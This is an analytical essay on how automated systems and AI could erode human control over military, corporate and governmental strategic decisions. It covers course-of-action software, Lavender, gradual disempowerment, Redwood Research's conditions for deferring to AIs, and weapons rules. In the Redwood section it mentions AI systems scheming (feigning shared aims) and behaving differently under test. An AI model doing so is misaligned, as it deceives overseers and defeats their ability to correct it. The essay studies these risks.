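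### How lower levels shape the choice of goals

People who make strategic decisions depend on others, or on machines, to tell them what is happening and what they can do about it. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes software that would automate military planning. The software would analyse the mission, predict what the enemy will do, write several possible plans and compare them in simulated battles. It is meant to support commanders, who receive far more information than they can process.

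Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, warn that a list of options from a machine can narrow a commander's thinking before any human review begins. They report that early systems for intelligence and surveillance have already had this effect, but they don't name a case. A simple example with invented numbers shows how it could happen. Software writes five plans for capturing a town and shows the commander the three fastest:

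| Plan | Days needed | Expected civilian deaths | Shown to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 300 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 250 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 240 | Yes |
| D | 6 | 40 | No |
| E | 12 | 30 | No |

The commander would accept one extra day for every 30 deaths avoided. By that standard plan D is clearly the best, but the commander never sees it and chooses plan B. Whoever programmed the software to rank plans by speed has made part of the strategic decision, perhaps without realising it. The commander could guard against this by asking to see all five plans, or by telling the software how to weigh days against deaths. Human staff officers also leave out plans, but a commander can usually ask them what they rejected and why.

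Machines also affect strategic decisions through the information they supply. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles, when they had actually detected sunlight reflected from clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved many more missiles. He was useful as a check because he had a reason for doubt that did not come from the satellites.

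*A Digitized, Efficient Model of War* (Barrett-Taylor and Wilde, 2025) argues that targeting systems encourage armies to fight a digital model of the enemy built from whatever sensors can measure. During the Vietnam War, US forces used computer-processed data from sensors in the jungles of Laos to help them attack supply routes. The project was expensive and at best mildly successful, and the enemy easily fooled the sensors. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US and its allies sent teams to study local culture, but commanders arguably set their work aside because it didn't fit the targeting process.

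These cases show that hitting targets efficiently is not enough to win a war. They are weaker evidence that targeting systems changed governments' goals, since all of these wars also went badly for other reasons.

Gaza is a more direct example. In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that software called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In earlier wars, they said, the army had targeted only senior commanders in their homes, partly because checking each person took so long. After the attack of 7 October 2023, it decided to include junior members of Hamas's military wing. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, though they knew the software was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking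 intelligence.

If the officers' account is accurate, people made the strategic decisions, which were to attack junior members and to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each one. But the software made this policy practical. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve the whole list in about five working weeks. Without the software, the army would probably have had to use a much shorter list.

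A plan under way can also become too difficult to abandon. On 1 August 1914, the German emperor, Wilhelm II, thought that France might stay out of the coming war and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The general in charge of the railways later argued that his staff could have done it. Wilhelm had the authority to change the goal, but he couldn't tell whether Moltke was right. A leader who relies on an AI system to judge how difficult it would be to change course would be in a similar position.

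### The goal hierarchy and how failure spreads

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It arranges goals in a hierarchy in which operational goals support tactical ones, which support strategic ones. At the top are ideals, such as an organisation's mission or a person's idea of a good life.

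They give the example of a tourist driving to the airport who meets heavy traffic. If she changes her route, she can still catch the flight. If it is too late for that, she can book another flight and save the holiday. If she refuses to change her route, she misses the flight and loses the holiday. A small operational failure has then defeated a higher goal because she didn't change a lower one in time. People in charge of automated systems therefore need to be able to change the machines' goals during the work, as well as set them at the start.

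Failures at a lower level don't always spread. A delivery company that loses one lorry can send another, but an earthquake that stops most of its lorries at once also stops the deliveries. AI agents that all run on the same model are more likely to fail together, because they share its weaknesses. Anthropic found this when it appointed an AI chief executive to supervise its AI shopkeeper.

A company can also lose control while every measurement looks good. If it pays a driver to scan each parcel at the right address, the driver can scan the parcel and then steal it, and the company finds out only when customers complain. Managers could prevent some thefts by watching drivers constantly, but Chin and colleagues point out that tight restrictions also make it harder for people to deal with surprises. Giving up some control at a lower level can therefore increase control at a higher one, as when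 a company lets its drivers choose their own routes.

The level of a decision also depends on whose goals are at stake. Hiring one driver is an operational matter for the company, but taking the job may be a strategic decision for the driver. So a company's directors could keep full strategic control over their AI systems while their employees and customers lose control over much of their own lives.

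### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society as a whole even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Governments currently need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If machines did the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI companies, much as some governments fund themselves from oil, and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

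Companies would need fewer workers, and people might have less money to spend. Machines might also produce most of the culture that shapes what people want. These changes could reinforce each other. For example, a company that no longer depends on workers could use its profits to lobby for laws that weaken workers further.

Lee's system of review does not prevent this. Every chief executive could study each AI proposal carefully and approve only those that serve the company. The combined result could still be a society that most people would have rejected, because nobody was reviewing the proposals' combined effect. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measuring how much influence people have, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's influence.

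The argument assumes that institutions serve people largely because they need those people, and history supports this only in part. Slave owners needed slaves' labour but treated them terribly. Pensioners do little paid work, but many governments spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, although its democratic institutions were well established before it found the oil. Laws and voting can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs. It is less certain that they would still do so if almost everyone were in that position, which has no historical precedent.

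### Handing over strategic decisions on purpose

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that people may eventually have to hand over many strategic decisions too. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, expects that keeping these decisions in human hands will become increasingly uncompetitive as AI systems improve, and that people will be unable to control very capable systems by force. Redwood uses "full deference" to mean that AI systems do nearly all the work of developing their successors, dealing with other dangers and making strategic decisions about both.

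It attaches several conditions. The systems must not be scheming, that is, pretending to share people's aims while secretly pursuing others. They must work honestly and competently even when nobody can check their work. They also need good judgement where feedback is poor or absent, such as when deciding whether it is safe to build a more capable system. And they must remain corrigible, which means letting a chosen group of people correct them.

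Under Redwood's proposal, people would keep the decisions that depend most on values, such as how the world should be governed in the long run. This partly fits the division between choosing ends and choosing means. But Redwood would let AI systems weigh the danger of an accident against the danger of falling behind a rival, which is part of deciding how fast to develop AI.

People could hand over control in stages. If AI systems were trustworthy at research but poor at strategy, people could keep making the strategic decisions until later systems improved. Redwood would prefer to defer to systems only slightly more capable than required, because less capable systems are easier to check and less likely to be scheming. It hopes that if the first systems are good enough, they will make their successors more trustworthy. It is fairly confident that something like this effect exists but uncertain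 how hard it would be to achieve.

The main difficulty is testing these conditions. Developers can check a system on problems with known answers, but they would be relying on it for problems whose answers they don't know. Redwood's plan also assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming and other reasons why a system might behave differently in tests. It tentatively estimates that well-prepared systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead over rivals, but says that a rushed handover would be extremely dangerous and that more time would be much better.

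If the systems remain corrigible, people can still stop them. But people who no longer understand the reasons for a strategy can't easily tell when to stop them. Like Wilhelm II, they would have authority over a plan they couldn't judge.

### Rules that reserve decisions for people

Diplomats and campaigners often say that weapons must remain under "meaningful human control". According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons, and it became a central theme of United Nations talks the following year. The term still has no agreed definition and is not part of the international law of war.

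In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, so a weapon should hold its fire if the reason for the attack disappears. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for it. A drone could meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot, and a system in which an officer approves a name every 20 seconds might meet neither.

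The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), this requirement was still in place in mid-2026 but lacked a clear definition. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can even agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

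The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. In 2018 US officials said at the UN talks that human judgement means broad involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive exempts from this review some operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks. The exemption makes sense for a system such as Patriot, which often has to fire before a person could approve it.

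In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed rules as part of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association reports that they would require systems to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control. Systems would also have to record how they selected their targets, which would help investigators find out whether an operator's approval had meant anything. The department's testing office would check that systems work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), was still before Congress in early December, so the committee's rules were not yet law.

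The US government is pushing its armed forces to use more AI. In June President Trump ordered the military to speed up its use of the technology (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and a Pentagon memo aimed to speed up its creation (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Critics warned at a September hearing that AI targeting may become too fast for people to verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Bengio and Hinton predicted this pressure, but so far it has mainly affected how armed forces fight rather than who decides to go to war.

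The clearest rule is for nuclear weapons. After President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, both governments announced that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it included no way to check whether either country was complying. The Senate committee's text would go further for the United States by banning the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

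Neither the statement nor the Senate text keeps AI out of the steps before the decision. The committee did not adopt a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from selecting nuclear targets. Software could therefore detect an apparent attack, estimate its size and write the list of responses, and a president with only minutes to decide would choose one. This would satisfy a rule that a person must make the decision, but the rule would protect people much less if everything the president knew came from the same software. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review contained a broader commitment to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision.

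### What would count as evidence

Lee and his critics mostly disagree about the future, but their predictions differ in ways that people could measure.

| What to measure | Result that would favour lasting human control | Result that would favour its loss |
|---|---|---|
| How often reviewers catch test proposals that conflict with a stated goal | They still catch most of them after years of good proposals | They catch fewer as the AI systems improve |
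| How organisations perform after they drop human review | Accidents, fines and lawsuits cancel out their gains | They outgrow careful rivals, who then copy them |
| How often leaders choose an option that was not on the machine's list | They do so regularly, and the results are good | They almost never do, or can't get other options |
| What it costs to stop a project that machines run | The cost stays low enough for leaders to stop some projects | The cost rises until leaders stop trying |
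| How governments treat people as revenue from wages falls | Services and voters' influence hold up | Both decline, even where elections continue |
| Who changes the aims of a military operation | Commanders set them and can explain why | Software changes them during the operation |

A fall in how often people reject AI proposals could mean better proposals or less careful reviewers, as with corrections to AI-written code. An organisation can separate these explanations by including test proposals, much as airports test screeners with pictures of weapons. Each test proposal would be a well-written plan that pursues a goal the organisation's leaders have already ruled out.

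Redwood's argument needs a different test, because it depends on whether AI systems would make better strategic decisions than people. An organisation could ask an AI system what it would do about each major decision and seal the answer for years. The leaders would then compare the answer with what they did. This comparison would rely partly on judgement, because they would never see how the AI's advice would have turned out where it differed from their decision. If their goals had changed in the meantime, they would also have to decide whether to judge the advice by the old goals or the new ones.
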